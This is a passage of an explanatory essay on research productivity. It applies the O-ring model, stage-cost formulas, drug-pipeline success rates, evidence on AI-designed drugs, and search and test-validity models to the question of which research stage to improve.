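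The worst stage matters more under the O-ring model, for two reasons. It has more room to improve, since validation can become four times as good and design only twice as good. The same absolute gain also raises the success rate more there. Adding 0.1 to the quality of validation raises the success rate by 40 percent, from 0.0625 to 0.0875, while adding 0.1 to design raises it by 20 percent, to 0.075. These comparisons ignore the cost of an improvement. If raising validation by 0.1 costs three times as much as raising design by 0.1, the team should start with design.

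When several stages get worse, the O-ring model predicts larger losses than a minimum rule does. In Kremer's example, the quality of two tasks in an economy, machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half, and production falls by 75 percent. Under a minimum rule, production would fall by only 50 percent if all tasks had been equally good before. In the O-ring model, the value of being good at any other task also falls by 75 percent, so people have less reason to train for it. Similarly, if a university's instruments and data storage both became half as reliable, a skilled experimenter would gain less from becoming more skilled.

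### Why good researchers work together

The gain from a small improvement in stage i is V multiplied by the qualities of all the other stages, so it grows as the others get better. This positive cross-derivative is the mathematical form of complementarity, and Kremer uses it to predict that firms will match workers of similar skill.

Suppose two laboratories each run two-stage projects and four researchers are available, two with a quality of 0.9 and two with 0.5. If each laboratory hires one of each, both have a success rate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, for a total of 0.90. If one laboratory hires both of the better researchers, its success rate is 0.81 and the other's is 0.25, for a total of 1.06. Replacing a researcher at 0.5 with one at 0.9 raises a laboratory's success rate by 0.36 if its other researcher is at 0.9, but by only 0.20 if the other is at 0.5. A laboratory that already has one good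 researcher can therefore offer a higher salary to a second, and the good researchers end up together.

Hiring a better statistician therefore helps a research team most when its experiments are already sound. Spreading talent evenly across laboratories gives a funder fewer total successes than concentrating it, but concentrating it lowers the weaker laboratory's success rate from 0.45 to 0.25.

The prediction reverses when one person serves as a backup for another. Kremer's example is two people assigned to a critical task, such as flying an airplane, that fails only if both of them fail. If two people each succeed 90 percent of the time and two others each succeed 50 percent of the time, pairing people of equal skill gives success rates of 99 and 75 percent, or 1.74 expected successes across the two pairs. Two mixed pairs each succeed 95 percent of the time, for 1.90 expected successes,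 so the best arrangement puts the strongest person with the weakest. Two analysts who work through the same data separately can back each other up if they can tell which of them is right when they disagree. Where such checks are possible, quantity can partly replace quality within a single project, contrary to Kremer's main assumption.

In *Teams*, Bonhomme (2021) looked for complementarity among economists who write papers together. He used 31,782 articles from 1995 to 1999, each with one or two authors, and measured their quality by the journals that published them. He then used a statistical model to divide the 4,825 authors into four types. On his scale, papers by two authors of the top type averaged 23.3 for quality, those by two of the second type 3.8, and those by one of each 10.1. Two matched pairs therefore total about 27, versus about 20 for two mixed pairs.

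Bonhomme's estimates for the upper three types are close to multiplicative. Replacing an author of the second type with one of the top type multiplies the paper's quality by between 2.3 and 2.7, whichever of these three types the other author is. The amount of quality added ranges from 2.5 to 13.2, whereas it would be constant if the authors' contributions simply added up. The pattern does not hold for the two lowest types, where mixed pairs do slightly better than matched pairs. Bonhomme calculates that total quality would be highest if the best authors were paired with each other but the weakest were not.

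This is fairly good evidence that a strong researcher contributes more when working with another strong researcher, and Bonhomme finds the same among inventors who file patents together. It is weaker evidence for the O-ring model. Two economists may share every stage of a paper instead of taking one each, and a journal's standing is a rough measure of a paper's quality. Interactions between co-authors also explain only about 2 percent of the variation in quality, while more than half comes from factors other than the authors' types. Clustering among good researchers would be even weaker evidence. Kremer notes that academics may seek out able colleagues because they learn from them, and that any production function with a positive cross-derivative leads to the same matching.

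### Where to put the best people

In Kremer's basic model, workers do all the tasks at once, so nobody can stop when a task goes wrong. He also gives a sequential version, in which workers notice a mistake as soon as it happens and stop work on the spoiled item. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the result was acceptable.

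The best workers end up in the late stages because the item gains value at each stage, so a late mistake destroys more. Suppose an item is worth 4 after an early stage and 10 after a late one. A worker with a quality of 0.9 has the early job, and one with a quality of 0.5 has the late job. If they swap, the late stage gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the early stage loses 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The swap adds 2.4 to their combined income, so the original assignment cannot last in a competitive market.

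In research, putting the weaker researcher first reduces wasted work. Suppose a team starts 100 two-stage projects, and one researcher succeeds at 90% of stages while the other succeeds at 50%. Forty-five projects succeed in either order. If the better researcher goes first, 90 projects reach the second stage, so the team carries out 190 stages in all. If the weaker one goes first, 50 projects reach the second stage and the total falls to 150. The better researcher then also handles half as many projects as the weaker one, so one senior scientist can finish the projects that two juniors start.

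This advice depends on noticing mistakes early. If nobody discovers a failure until the end, the team carries out 200 stages in either order and has no reason to save the better researcher for last. AstraZeneca often discovered its poor choices of drug candidate only in late clinical trials, after years of spending. A company in that position has good reason to put its best people on the first decision, the opposite of what Rembrandt did.

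### Mistakes in real research

The O-ring model assumes that mistakes at different stages are independent. Suppose that half of a laboratory's projects have a fault in design and half have a fault in testing. If the faults are unrelated, a quarter of the projects have neither fault. If the same misunderstanding of the chemistry causes both faults, they occur in the same projects, and half of the projects have neither. Correcting only the design then achieves nothing, because those projects still fail in testing. The laboratory could easily miss this if it tests only sound designs. They all pass, so testing looks perfect, and correcting every design seems certain to double the number of successes.

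When failures coincide as much as possible, the share of projects that succeed equals the quality of the worst stage. The minimum rule therefore applies to a laboratory whose mistakes all have the same cause, and the O-ring product applies to one whose mistakes are independent. Most laboratories probably fall somewhere in between.

The model also assumes that a mistake at one stage destroys the same fraction of value however good the other stages are. A flawed step in a mathematical proof comes close to this. If step 12 of 40 is false and the later steps rely on it, the theorem remains unproved even if the rest of the work is excellent. But the loss may not be total, because the first 11 steps are still true and the author may find a way around the gap.

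A contaminated sample ruins every measurement taken from it, and no statistical method can correct them. The project's loss depends on when someone notices. If the laboratory has kept clean samples, it can repeat the measurements, so it loses time and money but the result is just as valuable. If nobody notices, other laboratories may spend years looking for an effect that does not exist. The paper has then done more harm than good, so its value is negative, which stage qualities between 0 and 1 cannot represent.

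A badly written paper with sound data fits the model least well. Fewer people will read it, but the data keep their value, and someone can rewrite the paper without repeating the experiment. Bad writing may hurt the author more than the research. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss Kremer's paper in a podcast episode, *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*. Fradkin says that being a bad presenter can sink a scientific career, but that poor English may matter less now that researchers can write with ChatGPT's help. On this view, AI can help a scientist a great deal by making up for a single weakness, even if it adds nothing to the scientist's strengths.

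Weak stages also matter less when a team can avoid them. Benzell observes that the shuttle was once the only American way into space, but there are now two or three, each with its own weak points. Charles Jones argues that rich countries have enough substitutes that one problem seldom ruins production. Similarly, a well-funded laboratory can send samples elsewhere when its own instrument fails. The O-ring model takes the list of stages as given, so it exaggerates the damage a bad stage does to a team with other options.

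Mistakes that go unnoticed are harder to deal with, partly because they make a stage look better than it is. Of the sixteen battery projects, four reach validation, and one of the four produces a battery that lasts. Suppose the team replaces its five-month endurance test with a quick one that wrongly passes one of the three bad batteries. Two projects now seem to succeed, and the recorded quality of validation rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Someone who judged the new test by its pass rate would think it had doubled the team's output, although there is still only one good battery.

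## Projects that are both slow and likely to fail

Combining Amdahl's law with the O-ring model gives the time a project takes per success. That time also depends on how soon the team notices a failure and how much of its earlier work it can keep.

### Counting the failed attempts

The earlier figure of 128 months per success is based on the battery team taking every attempt to the end. Suppose instead that the team discovers each failure at the end of the stage where it occurs, abandons the project and starts a new one at the design stage.

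One success takes the team 52 months on average, which we can calculate by working backwards. One validation in four succeeds, so the team needs four validations. Half of all tests succeed, so it needs eight tests to get four candidates for validation. Half of all designs are workable, so it needs sixteen designs to get eight candidates for testing. The designs take 16 months, the tests take 16 and the validations take 20.

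In symbols, let cᵢ be the time or money that one run of stage i costs, and let qᵢ be the probability that the run succeeds. A stage needs 1/q runs on average for each success, so the team has to run stage i once for every qᵢ × qᵢ₊₁ × … × qₙ successes of the whole project. The cost per success is the sum over all stages:

C = c₁/(q₁q₂…qₙ) + c₂/(q₂…qₙ) + … + cₙ/qₙ

Each stage's time is divided by its own quality and by the quality of every later stage, because any later failure wastes the work. The quality of earlier stages does not affect this result, because projects that fail earlier never reach the stage.

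Working forward from the first stage gives the same total. A workable design takes an average of 1/0.5 = 2 months, counting the failed designs. A candidate that has passed testing takes (2 + 2)/0.5 = 8 months, and a battery that has passed validation takes (8 + 5)/0.25 = 52. A failure in design wastes one month, while a failure in validation wastes an average of 13. Prices in Kremer's sequential version follow the same equation, because the price of a half-finished good has to cover the wages and spoiled inputs that went into producing it.

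### How much work a failure destroys

Some failures don't require a complete restart. If a power cut ruins an endurance test, the team can test an identical battery without designing a new one. When a team can always repeat just the stage that failed, stage i takes cᵢ/qᵢ on average, and the battery project takes an average of 2 + 4 + 20 = 26 months.

| Rule | Design | Testing | Validation | Total months | Gain from instant design |
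|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1.14 |
| Retry only the failed stage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 26 | 1.08 |
| Restart from the beginning | 16 | 16 | 20 | 52 | 1.44 |

Real projects can fall between the last two rules. If the team has to return to testing after a failed validation but can keep the design, the total is 38 months.

The right rule depends on why projects fail. The figure of 26 months assumes that a second run has the same chance of success as the first, which is reasonable after a power cut. But if the battery failed because its material degrades, it will fail again, and the team needs a new material. Most late failures in drug development are of the second kind, so a restart is the better approximation there. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) reviews a study of drugs that failed in the second and third phases of clinical trials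 between 2013 and 2015. Lack of efficacy accounted for 52 percent of the failures and safety for 24 percent, while operational problems, which a repeat might fix, accounted for 3 percent.

The restart rule may still be too pessimistic, because it gives the sixteenth attempt the same chance as the first. A team that learns from its failures will need fewer than 52 months.

### Why timing one success is misleading

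In a successful battery project, design takes one month of eight, or 12.5 percent of the time. Under the restart rule, design takes 16 months of every 52, or 31 percent, and validation's share falls from 62.5 percent to 38 percent. Design's share is larger because all of the team's projects go through design, including the majority that fail.

Amdahl's formula still works if p is a stage's share of the total time spent per success. With p = 0.31, the maximum speedup from faster design is 1.44, not the 1.14 calculated from the successful project alone. That calculation can also overstate the gain. If the team repeats only the stage that failed, design takes 2 of 26 months, or 8 percent, because the team repeats validation most often.

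A case study of a celebrated discovery is therefore a poor basis for estimating what a tool could save, and a laboratory's records of all its projects, including the abandoned ones, are much better.

### Faster or more reliable

The restart formula also shows how much a small improvement in each stage is worth. Let Tᵢ be stage i's term in the sum, so that design, testing and validation have terms of 16, 16 and 20 months. The time that a stage takes affects only its own term. Its quality affects its own term and those of all earlier stages, because a higher success rate means that the team has to supply it with fewer candidates. For small changes, starting from the current speed,

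- a 1 percent increase in the speed of stage i lowers cost per success by Tᵢ/C percent;
- a 1 percent increase in the quality of stage i lowers it by (T₁ + … + Tᵢ)/C percent.

The effect of speed is thus the stage's share of total cost, and the effect of quality is the combined share of that stage and everything before it. For testing, these are 31 and 62 percent. Larger changes follow the same pattern:

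| Stage | Share of cost | Share including earlier stages | Gain from doubling speed | Gain from doubling quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 31% | 31% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Testing | 31% | 62% | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Validation | 38% | 100% | 1.24 | 2 |

In the first stage, speed and quality are equally valuable, because doubling either the speed of the design process or its success rate halves the average time needed to produce a workable design. In every later stage, a percentage gain in quality is worth more than the same gain in speed. But quality cannot exceed 100 percent, and the formula does not include what each improvement costs.

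Doubling a stage's quality still doubles an attempt's chance of success, as in the basic O-ring model, but it also makes attempts longer. If the design is flawless, no project stops after a month, so the average attempt lasts 5.5 months instead of 3.25, and the time spent per success falls only from 52 months to 44.

For the same reason, two teams with the same overall success rate can need very different amounts of time and money per success. If the battery team had a quality of 0.25 in design and 0.5 in both testing and validation, it would still succeed one time in sixteen, but it would spend an average of 34 months per success instead of 52. *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, by Roland and Baker of IQVIA, a consulting firm that advises drug companies on R&D, makes this comparison in money for two hypothetical drug companies. In both companies, 10 percent of the drugs that enter clinical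 trials reach an application for approval, and each phase has the same cost and length in one company as in the other. One company loses most of its drugs early, passes 90 percent of those that reach the last phase, and spends $2.9 billion per approval. The other loses more of its drugs late and spends $3.5 billion.

### When a faster stage raises the cost

So far, we have assumed that a faster stage is as reliable as the slow one it replaced. Suppose an AI system produces battery designs instantly, but the designs contain subtle faults that appear only when complete batteries wear out. The quality of validation falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Design now takes no time, testing takes 2/(0.5 × 0.15) = 26.7 months per success, and validation takes 5/0.15 = 33.3 months. The total rises from 52 months to 60, so the team would have done better to keep its slow designers.

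The break-even point is where 9/q = 52, or q ≈ 0.173. The 9 is the number of months it takes to bring a candidate through testing and run one validation when design is instant. Instant design saves 31 percent of the time, so it stops being worthwhile once the quality of validation falls by 31 percent.

The damage from design faults depends on the stage at which the team finds them. If testing catches them, design quality can fall by half, from 0.5 to 0.25, before the time saving disappears. If the team can spot a bad design immediately, quality can fall to almost any level, because replacing the design takes no time. A fast but error-prone design tool is therefore much less dangerous when the team also has a quick and accurate screen.

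Cheap later stages help in the same way. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that almost every stage of software development, including testing, can run on a computer, so an AI system can repeat the whole sequence thousands of times. Under the restart rule, if every stage costs a thousandth as much but fails as often as before, each success also costs a thousandth as much. A team that tests batteries or drugs can't make the same savings, because its expensive stages are physical.

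The calculation can also justify slower work. If more careful design raised the quality of validation from 0.25 to 0.35, the battery team could spend up to 2.3 months on each design, instead of one month, without increasing its average time per success.

Organizations do not always reward this kind of patience. Roland and Baker describe an early-stage research division that looks highly productive because it delivers many molecules on schedule, while the division that runs the late trials is blamed when those molecules fail. AstraZeneca had roughly this pattern between 2005 and 2010, with success rates above the industry average in early stages and below it in late ones. The company then ran fewer projects and adopted stricter criteria for continuing them. The share of drug candidates that made it through the last phase of trials rose from 4 percent to 19 percent in 2012–2016. AstraZeneca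 changed several things at once, so the stricter criteria may not explain the whole increase, and Roland and Baker note that companies usually start such reforms when productivity is at a historic low, from which some recovery is likely anyway.

### The drug pipeline in 2010

Paul, Mytelka and Dunwiddie (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, built the best-known model of this kind at the drug company Eli Lilly. They summarized productivity, P, as

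P ∝ (WIP × p(TS) × V) / (CT × C)

WIP, or work in process, is the number of projects under way, p(TS) is the probability of technical success, V is the value of a success, CT is the cycle time from start to finish, C is the cost, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In this summary formula, a 10 percent increase in the overall success rate has the same effect as a 10 percent increase in value. Finding out which stage to improve requires breaking down the success rate, time and cost by stage.

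Kimmitt and Vieira reproduce the success rates and cycle times that Paul and colleagues assumed based on data from 13 large companies and Lilly's own records. In the first three stages, which make up discovery, researchers find a compound that acts on the chosen target in the body, turn it into a promising lead, and refine the lead. They then do preclinical work to test the compound before any human takes it. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the restart formula to these figures. A project-month is one month of work on one project.

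| Stage | Success rate | Months | Runs per launch | Project-months per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-to-hit | 80% | 12 | 24.3 | 292 |
| Hit-to-lead | 75% | 18 | 19.4 | 350 |
| Lead optimization | 85% | 24 | 14.6 | 350 |
| Preclinical | 69% | 12 | 12.4 | 149 |
| Phase I trials | 54% | 18 | 8.6 | 154 |
| Phase II trials | 34% | 30 | 4.6 | 139 |
| Phase III trials | 70% | 30 | 1.6 | 47 |
| Submission to launch | 91% | 18 | 1.1 | 20 |

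Discovery takes a third of the 162 months needed to produce one successful drug. Including failed projects, each launch takes about 1,500 project-months, and discovery accounts for two thirds of them. Making discovery instant would then seem to offer a 2.95-fold gain, compared with the 1.5-fold gain calculated from the successful drug alone.

That comparison assumes that every project-month costs the same, but a month of a late trial, which may involve hundreds of patients, costs far more than a month of a discovery project, which needs none. The table below repeats the calculation with a month of clinical trials costing ten times as much as a month of anything else, a ratio chosen only for illustration.

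| Improvement | Gain if all months cost the same | Gain if trial months cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Instant discovery | 2.95 | 1.28 |
| Phase I never fails | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| Phase II never fails | 2.71 | 2.43 |
| Phase III never fails | 1.42 | 1.43 |

The gain from instant discovery depends heavily on the relative cost of trials, but the gain from better Phase II results hardly does. Phase II comes late enough that its failures waste much earlier work, and its 34 percent success rate leaves more room for improvement than any other stage's. Submission comes even later, but 91 percent of submissions already succeed.

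When Paul and colleagues varied the success rates, costs and cycle times in their model, the success rates in Phase II and Phase III mattered most. IQVIA's later *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* also calls success rates "usually the most important driver" in its own model. *Sustainable rare diseases business and drug access*, a review of the economics of rare-disease drugs, cites research in which cutting the failure rate by 25 percent in Phase II and 20 percent in Phase III lowers the cost of a new drug by about 37 percent. The same two changes also lower the 1,500 project-months above by about 37 percent.

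In Roland and Baker's model, speed matters mainly because a longer trial ties up money that could have earned a return elsewhere. They estimate that one company with an unusually long Phase II would save $231 million per approval by shortening it to the median. Another company, with an unusually low success rate in Phase II, would save $1.3 billion by raising that rate to the median. Shortening the trial would be worth more than the model estimates if it also reduced staffing or if the company gained from reaching the market early.

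The figures in the 2010 model are old, but some are still close to later estimates. Multiplying its success rates from Phase I onward gives 11.7 percent, and a 2016 study that Kimmitt and Vieira review found 11.8 percent. Two estimates from 2019 differ more: one is 13.8 percent, and the other is 7 percent for 2015–2017. Estimates for Phase II alone range from about 20 to 49 percent in studies published in 2019 and 2020. Nearly all of the studies still find that Phase II has the lowest success rate of the three trial phases.

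Studies also disagree about whether failed projects take as long as successful ones, as the calculation above assumes. One study in the review found that failed drugs finished Phase II about eight months sooner than successful ones, while another found that successful drugs were faster. If failures do end sooner, Phase II takes less time than the table suggests.

### Drug candidates designed by AI

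If AI made Phase II much more reliable, that would change this picture more than any speedup of discovery. The most widely cited evidence comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which examined drugs and vaccines from companies built around AI. Of the 24 that had completed Phase I, 21 (87.5 percent) succeeded, as did four of the ten that had completed Phase II. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review that reports these counts, describes the 40 percent success rate in Phase II as within the usual range for the industry.

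Raising the Phase I success rate in the 2010 model from 54 to 87.5 percent, with everything else unchanged, lowers the work per launch from about 1,500 project-months to 1,000, an improvement by a factor of 1.49. That is a large effect for a stage that few people regard as the main obstacle, but much of it comes from the low starting rate. The 2019 study with the 13.8 percent overall rate found a Phase I success rate of 66 percent, and starting from that rate, the factor is only 1.25.

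Even that may overstate what AI contributed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI-derived drugs address well-understood biology and use chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Such drugs might have done well in Phase I even if they had been designed without AI. A fair test would compare them with conventional drugs aimed at similar targets.

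A plausible explanation for the difference between the two phases is that AI is good at designing molecules without yet being much better at choosing targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, while Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. Oettl gives a similar account. He divides research into generating questions, ideas and designs and then testing them, and argues that AI has transformed the choice of candidate molecule in drug discovery, so the bottleneck has moved to clinical trials.

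Individual drugs fit this account, although each could have failed for its own reasons. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical failures, Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes another AI-designed drug, DSP-1181, which its developers dropped despite a favorable safety profile in Phase I. The same review concludes that AI's main benefit may be faster discovery, not a higher chance of clinical success. A 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*, quoted by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, found that AI-discovered drugs failed in Phase II at a similar rate to other drugs, and that none had yet passed Phase III.

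Ten completed trials are too few to show whether AI has greatly improved the Phase II success rate or made it worse. Four successes in ten are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. In the version of the 2010 model with expensive trials, a fall in the Phase II success rate from 34 to 26 percent would cancel the entire gain from instant discovery. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take hundreds of completed trials.

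## When only the best attempt matters

The calculations so far treat weak stages and failed projects as losses. But if a hundred laboratories look for a better battery and one finds it, everyone can use that battery, and the other 99 have lost only time and money. A field that advances this way can do well even if most of its work is poor.

### Strong links and weak links

Adam Mastroianni makes this argument about science as a whole on his blog, Experimental History. He calls a problem *weak-link* if overall quality depends on the worst parts and *strong-link* if it depends on the best. A car engine is a weak-link problem, because good spark plugs don't make up for a broken transmission. Music is a strong-link problem, because people listen to the songs they like and ignore the rest. Venture capital is also a strong-link problem, because one billion-dollar company pays for many that fail.

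Mastroianni thinks science is like music. Phlogiston, the luminiferous ether and the reading of character from bumps on the head have all disappeared, while better theories have lasted. He concludes that scientists put far too much effort into preventing bad work. By his figure, peer review takes about 15,000 years of combined labor every year, and reviewers are less likely to approve novel, risky or interdisciplinary work, which may include the best work. He also sees no point in projects that repeat published studies and report that only 36 percent hold up, because he thinks most studies would not matter even if they were right.

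He admits that worse ideas can waste resources, that frauds can mislead people for a while, and that sorting good theories from bad can take longer than a lifetime. These are large concessions when the question is how much knowledge a given amount of time and money yields. The survival of good theories is evidence that science finds them eventually, but it is weak evidence of how much time and money the search takes.

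### Multiplying within a project, choosing among projects

The O-ring model and the strong-link argument can both be right because they apply at different levels. Within one project, the success rates of the stages multiply, so a brilliant design does not make up for a battery failing validation. Across projects with the same goal, the best result may be the only one that matters.

If each attempt succeeds with probability P and the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − P)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

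1 − (1 − P)^N

For the battery team, a single attempt succeeds with probability P = 0.0625. The probability of at least one success rises to 0.48 with ten attempts and 0.96 with fifty. More attempts can therefore make up for lower quality, although Kremer rules out substituting quantity for quality within a single attempt. Twenty attempts give a probability of 0.72, almost as high as the 0.74 for ten attempts by a team that has doubled the quality of one stage.

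Each further attempt adds less than the one before. Fifty attempts produce about three successes on average, but if the world needs only one such battery, the second and third add little. Going from 50 attempts to 100 doubles the cost and raises the probability of at least one success only from 0.96 to 0.998.

Repeated attempts can also take place inside a single stage. In *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), overall productivity is the product of productivity in each of Oettl's four stages, which run from generating questions to testing designs. Within the design stage, however, an AI model proposes one candidate molecule after another until one passes its test. If each candidate passes with probability γ and the team runs δ tests a month, it finds a working molecule every 1/(γδ) months on average. Faster testing can therefore make up for an AI model whose candidates rarely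 pass, but not for a badly chosen question.

Quantity can replace quality only if each attempt takes little work, failures are independent, and someone can recognize a success. The battery attempts take a fair amount of work. Fifty of them take about 160 team-months, even if the team abandons each one at its first failure, compared with an average of 52 if it makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first success.

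### Which option to try first

A team that searches one option at a time also has to decide where to start. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher who will use only the best result.

In his example, a company wants a cheaper production process and can develop one or both of two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, for an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. Starting with omega lets the company avoid paying for alpha if omega works and still develop alpha if it doesn't. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023),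 a survey of later work, adds that trying the riskier option first gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

Weitzman's rule gives every option a *reservation price*, the certain reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between accepting it and trying the option. The searcher tries the option with the highest reservation price first and stops once the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of everything untried. For a project that costs c, succeeds with probability p and is then worth R, the reservation price without interest is

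z = R − c/p

The term c/p is the project's cost per success. If every project would yield the same reward, the searcher should start with the one that has the lowest cost per success. When rewards differ, a project with a small chance of a large reward can rank higher. Suppose two projects each cost 10. One has an even chance of yielding 100, and the other has a one in ten chance of yielding 500. Both have an expected net gain of 40, but their reservation prices are 80 and 400, so the searcher should try the second project first.

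Results below the reservation price have no effect on the order. A project that might otherwise produce something mediocre ranks no higher than one that might otherwise produce nothing, which is a precise version of the claim that bad results barely matter. The searcher still pays for every option it tries. Weitzman assumes that trying an option reveals its exact worth, that rewards are independent, and that the searcher can neither try several options at once nor abandon one halfway. He thought something like his rule would still be useful without these assumptions, but he could not prove it.

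### Why breakthroughs become rarer

Weitzman's searcher has a fixed list of options, while a research field keeps producing new ideas, each of which counts only if it beats the best one so far. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, treats ideas as random draws from a distribution that does not change. Each of the first n ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the nth idea beats all earlier ones with probability 1/n. The expected number of record-breaking ideas among the first n is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n + 0.58. On average, ten ideas include 2.9 records, a hundred include 5.2 and a thousand include 7.5.

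How much these records are worth depends on how common exceptional ideas are. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so ten times the work brings a modest improvement. Kortum shows that a constant flow of records produces steady growth only if quality follows a *Pareto distribution*, which has a long upper tail. On average, each record is then the same percentage better than the last. Even so, in his model productivity is proportional to total past research raised to a power, generally less than 0.1 in statistical estimates. With a power of 0.1, ten times as much research raises productivity by only 26 percent.

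This offers another explanation for a trend that Mastroianni cites as evidence. The US government spends about ten times as much on science as it did in 1956, after inflation, while scientific productivity has fallen for decades. Mastroianni blames policies designed for weak-link problems. The published version of Kortum's paper, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), starts from a similar puzzle: US research employment grew sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. His model reproduces that pattern without including peer review. For simplicity, Kortum left out the possibility that one discovery improves the ideas available to later researchers, which could slow the decline.

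### Failures with a common cause

The probability of 0.96 for fifty battery attempts depends on their failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that all fifty rely on the same theory of how the material stores charge, and that the theory has an even chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every attempt fails. If it is right, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.125. A single attempt still succeeds one time in sixteen, but repetition helps much less:

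| Attempts | Independent failures | Shared theory that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

If all the attempts rely on the same theory, no number of them can raise the probability of success above 0.5. The team would do better to split its attempts between two theories, even if the second looked somewhat less promising.

Stroke research may be a real case of many attempts failing for the same reason. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a review of drug discovery, reports that despite massive investment, there is no evidence that preclinical results on stroke carry over to patients. If the animals used in preclinical studies differ from patients in some important way, testing more drugs on them will not help. But each drug could instead have failed for its own reasons.

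Laboratories that agree may still share a flaw. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* describes a simulation of researchers who propose and compare statistical models. When most of them favored overly complex models, their results were highly reproducible but they rarely discovered the true model, because their comparisons kept selecting the same wrong one. Groups that searched the full range of models found the truth quickly, although fewer of their results replicated. Fifty teams that let the same AI system choose their materials might likewise agree and all be wrong.

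### Recognizing a success

Making many attempts is useful only if someone can tell which ones worked. The *specificity* of a test is the share of bad candidates that it rejects. Suppose 1 percent of candidates are good and a test passes 90 percent of those. Of 1,000 candidates, 10 are good and 9 of them pass. If specificity is 90 percent, 99 of the 990 bad candidates also pass, so only 8 percent of the candidates that pass are good. If specificity is 99 percent, about 10 bad candidates pass, and 48 percent of the candidates that pass are good.

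At 90 percent specificity, catching the last good candidate would raise the share of positives that are real only from 8 percent to 9. Testing 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 would produce 90 real successes, along with 990 false ones. If each positive needs a follow-up study, the laboratory would still pay for 12 studies per real success, compared with about 2 at the higher specificity.

A field can therefore mistake bad results for its best ones. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* reports that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 high-impact findings in preclinical cancer research and confirmed only six. A team at Bayer could replicate about a quarter of published preclinical studies. Researchers had written many papers that built on some of the failed findings without checking them. This is a problem for the strong-link argument, because Amgen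 had picked prominent results, and a researcher who followed only the most celebrated work would have followed many of the findings that failed. The original scientists need not have been careless. In the example above, even an honest laboratory with 90 percent specificity would be wrong about 92 percent of its positives.

Mastroianni says that peer review is bad at catching bad research. If so, abolishing it might let few more errors through, but readers would still need another way to find the good papers.

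### Better tests or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, asked how much a better test is worth compared with more drug candidates. They wanted to explain why the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Over part of that period, new methods had raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold.

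In their model, each candidate has a test score and a true outcome, such as its performance in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the test's *predictive validity*. A test with ρ = 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with ρ = 0 ranks them no better than chance. The company advances every candidate that scores above a threshold. Testing more candidates lets it set a higher threshold, for example by advancing the top one in 1,000 instead of the top one in 100.

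Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the advanced candidates would be good if 1 percent of all candidates were good, and if only one in 100,000 was. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many candidates did. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small, or fail to detect it because of experimental noise, but would consider a tenfold increase in testing large.

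A simpler calculation with the same bell curves shows why. On average, a candidate's true quality is its score multiplied by ρ, with both measured in standard deviations above the mean. For the top-scoring candidate, this gives:

| Candidates tested | True quality at ρ = 0.4 | True quality at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |

If ρ = 0.4, a company that tests 1,000 candidates gains more from raising ρ to 0.5 than from testing 10,000, but a company that tests only 100 gains slightly more from testing 1,000 than from raising ρ to 0.5. Each improvement makes the other more valuable, so a tenfold increase in candidates adds more when the test is good. Scannell and Bosley find that with a very poor test, even several orders of magnitude more candidates barely help. Extra testing is most valuable when ρ is high and good candidates are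 very rare.

Several mediocre tests do not easily replace a good one. If the top tenth of candidates count as good and each test passes its top-scoring tenth, a single test with a correlation of ρ = 0.9 with the true outcome needs 14 candidates for each good one it passes. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 need 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70. The single test also passes a higher proportion of good candidates. Adding a second test can lower that proportion if it mostly repeats the first test's errors and has little connection with the true outcome. Tests with unrelated errors are more informative together, though fewer candidates pass them all.

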